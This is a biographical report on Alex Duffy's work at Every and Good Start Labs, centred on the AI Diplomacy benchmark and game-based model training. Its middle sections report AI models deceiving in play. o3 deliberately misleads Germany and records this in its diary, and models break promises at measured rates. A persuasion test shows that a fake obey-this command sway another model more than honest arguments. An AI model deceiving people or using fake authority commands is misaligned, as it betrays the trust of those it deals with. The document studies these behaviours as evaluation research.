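# Alex Duffy: from writer at Every to founder of Good Start Labs

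## Early career and work at Every

Alex Duffy is the co-founder and chief executive of Good Start Labs, a company that uses games to test and train AI models. Before that he led AI training at Every, a media company that also makes software and trains other companies to use AI. At Every he reviewed new models, wrote a regular column and built AI Diplomacy, a project in which AI models play a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Good Start Labs grew out of that project and became a separate company in October 2025.

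Nearly all of this work concerns language models. A language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text and that answers written instructions. A prompt is the instructions and information that someone gives to a model. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. A reinforcement learning environment is a task setting in which a model acts and receives a score that developers use to train it.

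### Before Every

Duffy trained as an engineer. The Org's directory entry *Alex Díaz Cofré* lists a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering from Northeastern University and jobs at Ernst & Young, Hasbro and Amazon Robotics. The entry is a weak source because its heading does not match the name in its text, so this report omits its dates. Duffy did mention the Amazon job in *We Taught AI to Play Games* (2025), a podcast interview with Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper.

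In the same interview, Duffy said he started in AI education in 2021, when he was a co-founder of AI Camp. The company taught high school and college students, who built working AI products there, and Duffy was its head of product, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Duffy*, a conference biography. MarketScale's *ASU+GSV Summit*, which covered AI Camp's appearance at an education conference that year, reported that the company was founded to overhaul AI education because the field needed talented people. Duffy recalls teaching people to fine-tune GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-2 continued a piece of text and was poor at following instructions, so fine-tuning was the usual way to make it do a particular job. Most people had not tried a language model before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

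He later became vice president of AI at Salt AI. By his account, the company changed direction three times before it found a market in drug discovery, where he worked with the Ellison Medical Institute among others. According to AI Engineer, he led researchers on the drug discovery work and developed tools for building AI workflows. It also says that in 2024 he introduced Salt's platform as a way to combine language, images and video in collaborative software. When Shipper asked in 2025 what he was excited about, Duffy named software, life sciences and education, all fields he had worked in, as the ones where AI was already having large effects.

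### What kind of company Every is

Shipper and Nathan Baschez founded Every in 2020 as a bundle of business newsletters, according to AI Engineer's *AI media, productivity software, and consulting*. By September 2025 it had 15 full-time employees, a daily newsletter, a consulting arm and four apps for email, files, writing and dictation. Every (2025) put its annual recurring revenue at about $1.2 million and expected another $1 million to $2 million that year from consulting, where Duffy worked. Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* reported that the company had roughly 30 people in 2026.

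The parts of Every's business are meant to feed one another. Staff use AI for their own work, write about what they notice, build software where they find a gap, and teach clients what has worked. Shipper's rule is that every writer and builder does both, which helps explain how Duffy came to train clients, review models and program a board game in the same six months. Duffy said that nobody could train others in such a fast-moving field without also building things.

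Every's best-known articles are its "vibe checks", hands-on reviews that it often prepares with early access from the companies that make the models. Every also builds its products on those companies' models. Shipper told Platformer that the companies ask for Every's opinion before publication and that disagreements sometimes get heated, but that Every still publishes critical reviews. He thinks this independence has commercial value because nobody trusts a model company to rank itself. However, OpenAI supplied both the early access and some of the facts for Duffy's early reviews.

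### The early reviews

Every's author page for Alex Duffy lists 23 articles from January to November 2025, most of them written for the weekly column Context Window or about newly released models. Duffy and Shipper wrote the first big reviews together.

In January 2025 OpenAI gave Every early access to Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own. Operator used a web browser in one of OpenAI's data centres while the user watched. For Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent*, Duffy and Shipper gave it a series of errands and published each prompt with its result. Operator found two tickets for a Jamie xx concert when they chose StubHub, one of OpenAI's partner sites, but when they didn't choose a partner site, it ran into pages that blocked it. It asked sensible questions about an Uber ride and found a fare of $43.47. When they requested a house cleaner, it never asked where the customer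 lived and offered one in Virginia, presumably because its browser was running there.

In a longer task, Duffy and Shipper asked Operator to find out how Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of a user's listening, had changed over time. With a simple prompt, Operator got stuck in loops. When they told it to use Google's advanced search, which can filter results by year, it finished, but it took more than 20 minutes, needed several nudges and produced a mediocre report. They also asked it to read the first chapter of *War and Peace* and list what Tolstoy notices about human nature. It found the book easily but wrote a bland summary. They concluded that Operator was suited to repetitive chores but not to research.

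Less than two weeks later, Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Deep Research* used the same chapter to test deep research, a ChatGPT feature that read web sources for up to half an hour and then wrote a report with citations. Its report picked out details such as a prince who pays compliments like clockwork and a hostess with a fixed smile, and used them to interpret the chapter as a contest between feeling and social performance. The reviewers judged it far better than Operator's attempt, but the two prompts differed somewhat, so the comparison is loose. Shipper and Duffy also argued that the tool was especially useful for questions nobody had yet bothered to answer. The chapter is a doubtful example of this, because critics have been writing about Tolstoy's novel for more than a century.

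Their other tests were closer to ordinary use. Deep research wrote a 4,300-word history of Every in about ten minutes, using 22 links. When they asked for the best television under $1,000, it returned 15,000 repetitive words. The answer improved after they explained that the set would be in a bright room and used mostly for streaming. They recommended deep research warmly, though they complained that a user could not stop a run that had gone wrong and said they had a nagging doubt about whether every claim in the reports was true.

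GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released at the end of February, was harder to judge, and the testing methods became more unusual. For Every's *GPT-4.5 Won't Blow Your Mind. It Might Befriend It Instead* (2025), Shipper and Duffy gave GPT-4.5 and its predecessor GPT-4o two personality questionnaires designed for humans. The Dark Triad test scores narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and OCEAN scores openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4.5 scored as more extroverted and less neurotic than GPT-4o, a little lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism, and marginally higher on psychopathy. Two BuzzFeed quizzes showed no difference between the models. Such questionnaires record how a model describes itself, which may have little to do with how it behaves, and differences this small could easily be noise.

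The writing test was more useful. Shipper dictated a loose idea about why founders struggle to find problems to solve, and asked both models to clean up the transcript. GPT-4.5 first wrote an essay instead, because he had asked for one earlier in the conversation. In a new conversation it cleaned up the transcript, and he preferred its version to GPT-4o's because it opened plainly and built gradually. The reviewers concluded that GPT-4.5 wrote better and seemed warmer but followed instructions less reliably, and they postponed a final judgement until they had used it for some weeks.

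These verdicts are now out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system released that July that combined Operator's browser with deep research's ability to write reports, and later models have overtaken GPT-4.5. In the February review, Shipper and Duffy also made a more lasting point, that chatting with a model was no longer enough to find out what it could do and that Every would need new benchmarks. Duffy began building AI Diplomacy that spring.

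### Training other companies

Duffy's main job was teaching. He has said that those he trained included construction firms, very large corporations, finance companies, journalists and political campaign staff. Every says its method is to study how an organisation works, find where AI could help, and then train the staff on ChatGPT and similar tools. Duffy told Shipper that training clients had taught him the value of a change of attitude. Someone who suspects that a wrong answer came from the wrong context, instead of blaming the model, can do something about it. It is hard to say how much clients gained, because Every's own account includes its consulting revenue but no measurements of the clients' work.

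Duffy gave the fullest account of what he taught in *Your CEO Just Said 'Use AI or Else'*, a guide Every published in April 2025. It responded to a memo by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online commerce company Shopify. Fortune (2025) led its report with the memo's hiring rule, which required teams to show that AI could not do the work before asking for more people. Duffy skipped that rule and wrote for employees who now had to use AI and did not know where to begin.

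Duffy set out five steps for employees. The first is to start, using a task they already do, such as a weekly update, and to have the model ask questions about the goal before it writes anything. The second is to work out what they contribute, perhaps by asking what the team would miss if they disappeared for a week; otherwise they will use AI to produce filler. The third is to write down how a recurring task begins, what its stages are and what a good result looks like. This document can serve as both a prompt and instructions for a new colleague. The fourth is to automate whatever they find themselves repeating. Duffy had seen clients refine a prompt for extracting the main points from news or research papers, then give it to a bot that went through chosen sources and emailed a daily report. Finally, they should show colleagues what they tried, even if it is messy.

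The third step matters most. Duffy thought that what counts as good depends on the company and its customers, so someone who knows the job has to define it. He expected the next important AI products to come from people who had mastered their field first and AI second. He developed the idea in a July 2025 essay, *What I Learned About AI at the World's Most Famous Museum*, about RAISE, an AI conference at the Louvre in Paris. Investors there kept saying that the non-technical founder was dead. Duffy agreed only if "technical" meant being able to check whether something works yourself. His example was Alexandra Mysoor, whose company Alix uses AI to help families settle estates. She doesn't write code, but she had spent more than two years learning where families get stuck.

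The essay's other lesson was to combine speed with focus. Tao Zhang, a co-founder of the AI agent Manus, said his team spent seven months on an AI browser, used it daily, realised they could often do the tasks faster by hand, and dropped it. They built Manus in two months. When an engineer proposed a menu for choosing between models, Zhang refused, because ordinary users care about results. His account is that of a founder whose gamble had succeeded, and conferences seldom feature teams that moved just as fast and failed.

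### Learning to write

Duffy arrived at Every with years of experience in AI but little writing experience. Shipper said in the October 2025 interview that Duffy's first piece "wasn't good", and that Every could not have worked with him at that level without AI. Duffy recorded their conversations about his drafts and turned the feedback into prompts for the next one. Shipper said that Duffy never made the same mistake twice, and estimated that he made one to two years' progress in three or four months.

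This matches the advice in Duffy's April guide to write down what good work looks like and then reuse it. But the account is one employer's recollection, given on a podcast that celebrated Duffy's new company, and it doesn't show how much of his improvement came from the prompts rather than from other help. He wrote his first reviews with Shipper, and the April guide thanks a colleague, Katie Parrott, for editorial support. Every has since tried something similar on a larger scale. Shipper told Platformer that the company had collected 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee, used them to write a prompt for a copy-editing agent, and tested the agent against her earlier work. He called the result imperfect but useful.

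Shipper told the story to argue that companies should hire inexperienced people and give them AI. Duffy was less sure that his case supported this argument. He replied that he did not think he would have had the chance to write for Every without his background in AI and training.

Duffy's titles at Every changed with his work. The April guide lists him as consulting lead and staff writer, and by July he was head of AI training. An earlier version of his author page, Every's *Alex Duffy*, describes him as leading training for the consultancy. Shipper introduced him in that role in October, in the same conversation in which his departure was announced. Every's *Our Team* now lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Good Start Labs and as a contributing writer.

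## Building AI Diplomacy

The idea for AI Diplomacy came from a public exchange in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, discussed using games to test language models, and Noam Brown of OpenAI proposed Diplomacy. Brown had helped build Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022 and that played the game about as well as people do. Meta had trained Cicero on human games and paired its language model with planning software. Nobody knew how well general-purpose models would play without that training or software.

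Duffy started on a version in spring 2025. He told Every that it was well received on X and that he then asked Tyler Marques, a developer he had known for years, to join him. Marques built the server and turned Duffy's clumsy first display into a 3D map that runs in a browser. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) writes that he made the soundtrack himself, a 20-minute "space ballad" that took about six hours in an AI music generator. They launched on 5 June 2025 (Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, 2025), with a live stream on Twitch and open-source code. Other developers had made 88 copies of the code by early 2026, according to Good Start Labs' *AI Research Through Gaming*.

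### The rules

Diplomacy is a board game from the 1950s. Seven powers (Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) fight over a map of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to hold 18 wins. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and the others start with three of each.

Players start each turn by negotiating, privately or in front of everyone. In the version on Every's *AI Diplomacy* page, a model could send up to five messages. Then all the players secretly write orders, which take effect at the same moment. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. Every unit has a strength of one and each valid support adds one, so an army with one supporter defeats a lone defender. There are no dice, so a player who wants to break through often needs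 a rival's help, and nothing forces the rival to keep a promise. Players call the game with negotiation "full-press" and the game without it "no-press".

### One turn through the harness

Language models play Diplomacy through a harness, software that describes the game to the model, collects its messages and orders, and passes them to the game. Duffy's first harness gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Games froze, and the models made random moves that often broke the rules. Sam Paech, a researcher who had joined the project, then asked, "Could you play the game given this context?" Duffy admitted he couldn't, and the team rewrote the description in plain text.

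*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, preprint, August 2025) includes the resulting prompts. In one sample, Russia has a fleet in Sevastopol. The prompt lists the neighbouring spaces, the nearest foreign unit (a Turkish fleet two steps away in Ankara), the nearest supply centres Russia doesn't hold, and every move the fleet can make, with the units that could support each one. The model also receives its current goals, recent orders, entries from its private diary and its ratings of the other powers.

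All seven models then write their messages at the same time. After the talks, each one summarizes what it has agreed to, what it plans to do and whether it intends to keep its word. It also updates its rating of every other power on a scale from -2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). These notes help spectators, and the model also needs them because it doesn't see the full conversation again when it chooses its orders.

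The prompt for orders lists the legal moves and the ways a model's units can support each other. The model has to work out how to support another power's units. If it takes more than 30 seconds, or its answer is unreadable or illegal, the harness prompts it again. If that fails too, the unit holds, so a model that responds slowly or gives invalid orders will look cautious. In the negotiation phase, the default is to send no message.

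Duffy told Every that a builder faces three "infinite problem spaces": how to represent the game, which tools to provide and how to write the prompt. The map could be a picture or a list of borders, for example, and the diary is one of many possible tools. Nobody can try every combination, and the best one may differ by model, so he compared the work to playing an instrument. This also makes the results harder to interpret, since each score depends on both the model and the harness.

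### The June 2025 games

Each game had seven players, drawn from the 18 models that Every listed. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report on Duffy's launch essay, reports 15 games. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025), a newsletter from the same week, reports dozens, some lasting 36 hours. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or about six per model, which is enough to produce good stories but too few to rank the models.

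OpenAI's o3 won most often, by deceiving other players. In one game it played Italy while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Germany, was close to victory. o3 organised a coalition to stop Germany, secretly kept Germany alive, and then won the game itself. Firstpost describes a diary entry in which o3 recorded that it had deliberately misled Germany and planned to exploit its collapse. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, but Duffy thought it did so by understanding its options and carrying them out well. DeepSeek's R1 came close to winning more than once and, by his estimate, cost about a hundredth as much as o3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early.

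Anthropic's Claude models won no games. Shipper attributed this to honesty, but Duffy gave the narrower explanation that Claude kept pushing for a draw after being told in the prompt that a draw was impossible. In one game, o3 lured Claude away from an ally by promising a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude.

In October, Shipper also wrongly recalled that the launch had come before Claude Opus 4. Every's page lists Opus 4 among the players, and the team's launch post on Product Hunt describes the model refusing to betray anyone even when it was losing.

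The press focused on the models that behaved like villains. Firstpost led with lies and world domination, misnamed o3 "ChatGPT 3.0", and compared R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats because R1 had written, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy had called that threat unprompted. Nobody asked R1 for the message, but the standard prompt in the August preprint instructs every power to seek world domination and "expand aggressively". If the launch prompt was similar, the threat is less surprising.

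Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game*, gave each model a personality and traced that personality to the company that made the model. They then objected to their own exercise because people see betrayal and loyalty where there are only statistical patterns. Their warning about motives is fair, but a researcher can compare a model's diary with its messages to allies and its orders without settling whether it has motives.

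### Measuring the models

The launch games had no fixed line-up, so it was impossible to tell whether a model had won through skill or through luck in its neighbours. Duffy, Paech and five co-authors designed a more controlled test. They presented their paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it the following year.

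In the test that Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe, the model always plays France. Its six opponents are all copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model from the French company Mistral that anyone can download. Each model plays 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and each game stops in 1925 unless someone has already won. The score is:

Game Score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

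Y_alive is the year in which the model is eliminated, or the final year if it survives. SC is its number of supply centres at that point. W is 1 if the model wins and 0 if it doesn't, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900. If France wins in 1920 with 18 centres, it scores 25 for surviving, 18 for its centres and 5 for winning five years before the final year, 1925, for a total of 48. If France survives to 1925 with 10 centres but doesn't win, it scores 35.

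The preprint lists these averages next to each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
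| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

Survival alone is worth 25 points, so Gemma's average amounts to about four supply centres, one more than France has at the start. The test separates models like Gemma from the leaders, but it can't rank the leaders because the error margins of the top six all overlap. Duffy and colleagues suggest that more or longer games would help.

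They conclude that larger models play better. That is broadly right, but there are exceptions. For example, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outscored Qwen3, which has 235 billion. Performance in the game has a correlation of 0.651 with Chatbot Arena, where 1 would be a perfect match. General ability clearly helps, but it accounts for less than half of the variation between these models.

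Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. Testing one model cost from $15 for Mistral Small to $250 for o3. The low figure matters to the paper's main claim, that anyone can now run full-press Diplomacy with small, untrained models. Weak opponents help keep the test cheap, but they also limit what it measures. A high score shows that a model playing as France can beat six copies of Devstral-Small, but it might do much worse as Austria or against equally strong opponents.

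Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the problem. In one game the preprint describes, it played France and threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, until Italy did everything it asked, then invaded anyway. In another, it played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city, and o3 had eliminated it by the autumn of 1905. It accepted o3's terms for surrender, asked only that o3 keep its promise of an honourable exit, and offered intelligence about Italy. These two games were hand-picked and involved different countries, so they don't prove that the opponent's strength made the difference, but they suggest that a bully's score against weak players is a poor guide to how it would do against strong ones.

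Duffy's team also tested how negotiation affected the two leading models, o3 and Kimi-K2. The other powers stayed friendly to o3 even as its army grew, and the team wondered whether these good relations were keeping o3 from attacking its allies. With negotiation, o3 had beaten Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). When the team reran the test without negotiation, o3 won by 3.1 points, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally good (p = 0.021).

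The result fits the paper's idea, but it fits another just as well: negotiation may have helped Kimi-K2, which was good at frightening weak opponents. The paper also doesn't test whether the two gaps differ from each other. A rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that the difference between 0.65 and 3.1 could easily be due to chance.

### Promises and persuasion

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. One copy picked out promises in France's messages, and another checked them against the orders that followed. Across eight games per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. All four kept promises to stay out of a fight much more often than promises to join an attack or support another unit, which they broke 60 to 78% of the time.

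The paper interprets this pattern as strategic, with models keeping the promises that require little sacrifice. Mistakes in writing orders could explain part of it. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and support orders are among the hardest to get right, so a model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order would appear to have broken its word. To check the judging, the paper compares GPT-4o with itself at different settings and reports 84% agreement. This shows some consistency, but it doesn't establish that the judgments were correct.

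The persuasion test started from a prepared position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. One of three models played Turkey, and Mistral Small played everyone else. Turkey had a single phase of negotiation to improve relations. The researchers told it which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy or fairness, or a message posing as a command the recipient had to obey. They ran 20 trials for each method and counted a success whenever a power stopped rating Turkey an enemy.

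Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had almost no effect. Lies and apologies worked better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. The fake command worked in 31% of attempts and changed the ratings more than twice as much as the best honest or dishonest argument. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini had no success without the fake command. The paper acknowledges that these results cover only one small model's susceptibility. The test also measured only what Mistral Small wrote about Turkey and ended before the model gave orders, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped attacking when persuaded.

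### How much the prompt matters

Small models tended to leave their units in place. With the original prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and a player who only holds can't win. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps. They first told the model to put its own attacks ahead of helping allies, and holds fell to 45.8%. They then told it that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend, and holds fell to 40.8%. Finally, they told it in much stronger terms that holding never wins and that "your units are conquistadors, not castle guards", and holds fell to 24.1%.

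More aggressive play also won more games. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the last one. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce such a large jump.

To find better wording for the prompts, the team froze a game at an important moment and replayed that phase between 30 and 120 times with different prompts. This used about an eightieth of the text that full games would have needed. In the preprint, Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the list of possible moves, and also when it left out the history of earlier orders, which the model had tended to copy. Adding twelve worked examples of support orders also helped, but they improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support orders.

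A prompt that can triple a model's wins can also change how models rank. Duffy wrote in *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, published by Every in August 2025, that the aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". He later said that GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, had been very low on the leaderboard with the basic prompt and made the biggest jump of any model. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 that accepts very long prompts did best with the basic prompt, and o3 led overall.

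Duffy concluded that GPT-5 benefits from careful prompting and Claude suits people in a hurry, but 20 games as France are limited evidence for this. One reader pointed out in a comment on the article that Claude's results with the aggressive prompt varied enormously. The team had also tuned the prompts against weak opponents, which are usually safe to attack. The same advice might leave a model's own centres undefended against six strong players.

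These rankings are now out of date. In the latest table available, CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is first at 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is at 54%. CodeSOTA, a third party, doesn't say who ran the games or what the percentages measure, and none of the 15 models in the table is newer than 2025.

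## Founding Good Start Labs

AI Diplomacy became a company about four months after its launch. In Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), Shipper wrote that over 60,000 people had read the launch essay and almost 50,000 had watched the models play on Twitch. Duffy told Every that the Twitch figure counted unique viewers over a week, so it may include people who watched only briefly. Many of the viewers came from gaming and had no background in AI.

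Researchers at AI companies and universities asked for the data from the games, and according to Shipper, their requests led Duffy to start a company. Duffy's team also worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5 shortly before its release in August 2025. According to Inovia's *About Good Start Labs*, Noah Nagle of the venture capital firm met Duffy and Marques that month, when they had already begun working with major AI developers.

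Every announced the spin-out on 15 October 2025. Good Start Labs had raised $3.6 million in a round co-led by General Catalyst and Inovia. Inovia calls it a pre-seed round, which usually means a start-up's first outside money. Every and a group of individuals from AI developers such as DeepMind also invested. Duffy also named as investors Ben Feder, a former chief executive of the game publisher Take-Two Interactive, and Timothy Chen of Essence VC. Duffy would run the company, with Marques as co-founder.

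Every normally keeps the products it develops and adds them to its subscription. It had made one earlier exception, for Lex, which raised $2.75 million from True Ventures. Every remained a shareholder in Good Start Labs and an adviser to it, and it publishes Playtesting, Duffy's column about games and AI. Some of the company's most important claims have therefore appeared in a publication that stands to gain if the company does well.

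The name reflects Duffy's reservation about games. He told Every that people can practise and learn in a game, but that it is bad to get stuck there forever, so he thinks of games as "a good start".

### How the business works

The company first picks a game that tests something models do badly. Diplomacy tests planning and negotiation, and a joke-writing party game tests humour. Models then play, and the software records each decision and its result. Duffy pitches the same game for both evaluation and training. Developers can use the records to evaluate their models or as training data, or they can train a model inside the game, with the score as the reward.

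Good Start Labs can change the environment to fit each customer's idea of a good score, since one developer may care about winning and another about trustworthiness. To train a model that never lies, for example, Duffy suggested telling it not to lie in the prompt and adding a second program to check that its orders match what it promised in negotiations. The game would then reward honesty as well as, or instead of, conquest.

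Duffy has named OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere as companies that Good Start Labs worked with on evaluation. He gave no prices and did not say whether either had bought training data. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, Duffy (2026) also named Arcee, a US developer of open models, which was using the Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models, including the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. He did not report how much the training had helped.

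Selling tests conflicts somewhat with selling training. A model trained on Diplomacy should get better at the game, which makes its place on a public Diplomacy leaderboard weaker evidence of its general ability. The company would need to keep some games or positions out of training, or at least say which models had trained on the games it tests.

### Leaderboards, jokes and a contest

The company calls its AI Diplomacy environment Diplomacy Arena. At the spin-out, Every announced three leaderboards based on data from the environment. Performance ranks models by how well they win, Betrayal by how often they turn on allies to get ahead, and Prompt Impact by how much changing the prompt alters their behaviour. The third helps interpret the other two, because the team had already found that more aggressive instructions could transform a model's results.

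The first major partnership was with Bad Cards, an online game in the style of Cards Against Humanity. Players complete an absurd prompt with the funniest answer they can find, and a rotating judge picks the winner. Good Start Labs had AI models join in and used people's choices to build LOL Arena, a leaderboard of the funniest models. Every reported that the game had millions of monthly players, while Duffy later put the number at 1 million in *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It’s Learning by Playing Games Again*. By February 2026, according to Duffy, the company's AI agents had played hundreds of thousands of rounds alongside 2 million people.

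In November 2025 the best model, Grok 4 Fast, picked the card that people found funniest 47% of the time. Duffy took this to mean there was plenty of room to improve, but he did not say how many cards the model chose from. With two cards, 47% would be slightly worse than guessing, and with five it would be more than twice as good. People also disagree about jokes, so even a very funny person would score well below 100%. The natural comparison is how often two people pick the same card. The figure measures whether a model can recognise a joke that people like, which is easier than writing one.

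The company also planned a prompting contest, Battle of the Bots. Each contestant would write instructions for an AI agent, lock them in, and watch the agent play Diplomacy against the others. Duffy wanted to know whether a Diplomacy expert would beat someone who was simply good at prompting. A trickster whose agent sent its enemies a fake "God mode admin override" might well win too, because a fake command had been by far the most effective form of persuasion in the team's own tests. Duffy said the invited players included Diplomacy champions, International Math Olympiad winners and YouTube creators.

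In August 2025 Every advertised the contest for September, with $1,000 in prize money. In October Duffy thought it might be over by the time his podcast interview came out, but in November he set it for January 2026. Good Start Labs later said on its GitHub page that it hosts tournaments, but it named no past event or winner. No published result has come to light, so it is unclear whether the contest took place.

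### Snake and mathematics

Few customers need a model that is good at Diplomacy, so the business depends on transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. When the company launched, Duffy's main evidence was a study led by researchers at Rice and Johns Hopkins. He told Every that, in the study, vision models trained on games became better at mathematics than vision models trained on mathematics, and that he was working with one of the Rice researchers.

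*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, on two simple games. In its version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and a snake dies if it hits the edge, itself or its rival. The model receives a picture of the board and a description with coordinates, then names the best and worst next moves. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers generated 36,000 examples of each game.

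The trained model improved on three sets of mathematics problems with pictures. Its average gain was larger than that of MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of mathematics problems. This supports Duffy's summary, but the comparison includes only one mathematics-trained model, and a different set of problems or a better training method might have reversed the result.

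The games also involved more mathematics than their names suggest. The researchers had GPT-4o write hints for Snake, such as finding the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance, which is the number of steps across plus the number up or down. From a snake's head at (2, 3) to an apple at (5, 7), the distance is 3 + 4 = 7. Xie and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt was critical, and that Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and Rotation with questions about angles and lengths. The model therefore seems to have improved at the particular skills it practised, which makes the result easier to believe but narrower than the claim that games teach mathematics.

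A good control would keep the hints and remove the game, for example by having the model calculate distances between random points. If that worked equally well, Snake would be only a convenient source of exercises. The paper also cites research that casts doubt on whether this kind of training needs correct answers. Training a second copy of the model on Snake with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from learning to play.

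The same model nearly doubled its total score on seven Atari games it had never trained on, from 1,253 to 2,251. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pacman, where scores run much higher than in most of the other games. The model did better in five of the seven games, the same in Pong, and worse in Breakout, where its score fell from 9 to 0.

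### From Diplomacy to customer support

In February 2026 Duffy reported that after fine-tuning on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy in the company's own environment, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had improved by over 10% on other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It had also done better on Tau2, which tests how AI agents handle customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial work such as monitoring and maintaining equipment. Duffy's explanation was that Diplomacy rewards keeping track of context and adjusting to shifting priorities, which customer support also requires.

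The essay leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge this claim. It doesn't specify whether "10 percent" means ten percentage points or a tenth more than the original score. The results for Tau2 and AssetOpsBench appear only in a graph, and the text doesn't name the comparison model, presumably Qwen3-235B before the extra training. The graph's caption refers to improvement on "certain benchmarks" without making clear how many others the team tried.

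The company has published a model that appears to come from this experiment. The accompanying *Diplomacy RL* describes a 95-hour run of 3,184 games in December 2025. Qwen3-235B always played France, against six copies of Grok 4 Fast that did not learn. Each update used 128 games in groups of 16 and favoured choices from games that had gone better than others in the same group. The company trained a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged.

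The main part of the reward after each phase of the game was:

Reward = (change in supply centres) + 0.2 × (supply centres − 3)

If France added a fourth centre to its original three and held it for five phases, it would earn 1 point for the capture and 0.2 points for each phase, or 2 points in total. The model also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were negotiating, and lost points for sending messages at other times or misusing the software's commands. The reward did not depend on whether the messages were true, so the run lacked the honesty check that Duffy had described as an option.

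Over the run, the average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while the average number of supply centres rose from 3.93 to 4.87. The games stopped after ten phases, which cover only the first few years of the war. The model also took nearly twice as many turns per game, 221 instead of 117, so some of the higher reward may have come from sending more messages. Good Start Labs says these are training rewards, not a benchmark. The run stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates and had no separate test games.

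If this is the model in Duffy's essay, a modest improvement at Diplomacy came with better results in customer support. That is possible, but strategy may have had little to do with it. The model used 12 software tools to check the map, send messages, write in a diary and submit orders, and it lost points for incorrectly written commands. Practising careful tool use over hundreds of steps might help an agent with many office tasks, whatever the tools are for.

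The most useful control would be a third copy of Qwen3-235B, trained for just as long with similar tools on a dull task with no opponents. If the Diplomacy model still did better at customer support, Duffy's explanation would look much stronger. Repeating the training several times would also help, because a single run can turn out well by luck.

### From railroads to company filings

The company's next experiment is closer to such a test. It used *1830: The Game of Railroads and Robber Barons*, a board game in which players trade shares in railroad companies and build the companies' networks. Good Start Labs described the work in a post on Latent Space, an AI newsletter. *Game Training Transfer to Real-World AI Work*, a September 2026 article by NerdHeadz, a software agency that offers AI development, summarises the design but gives no scores.

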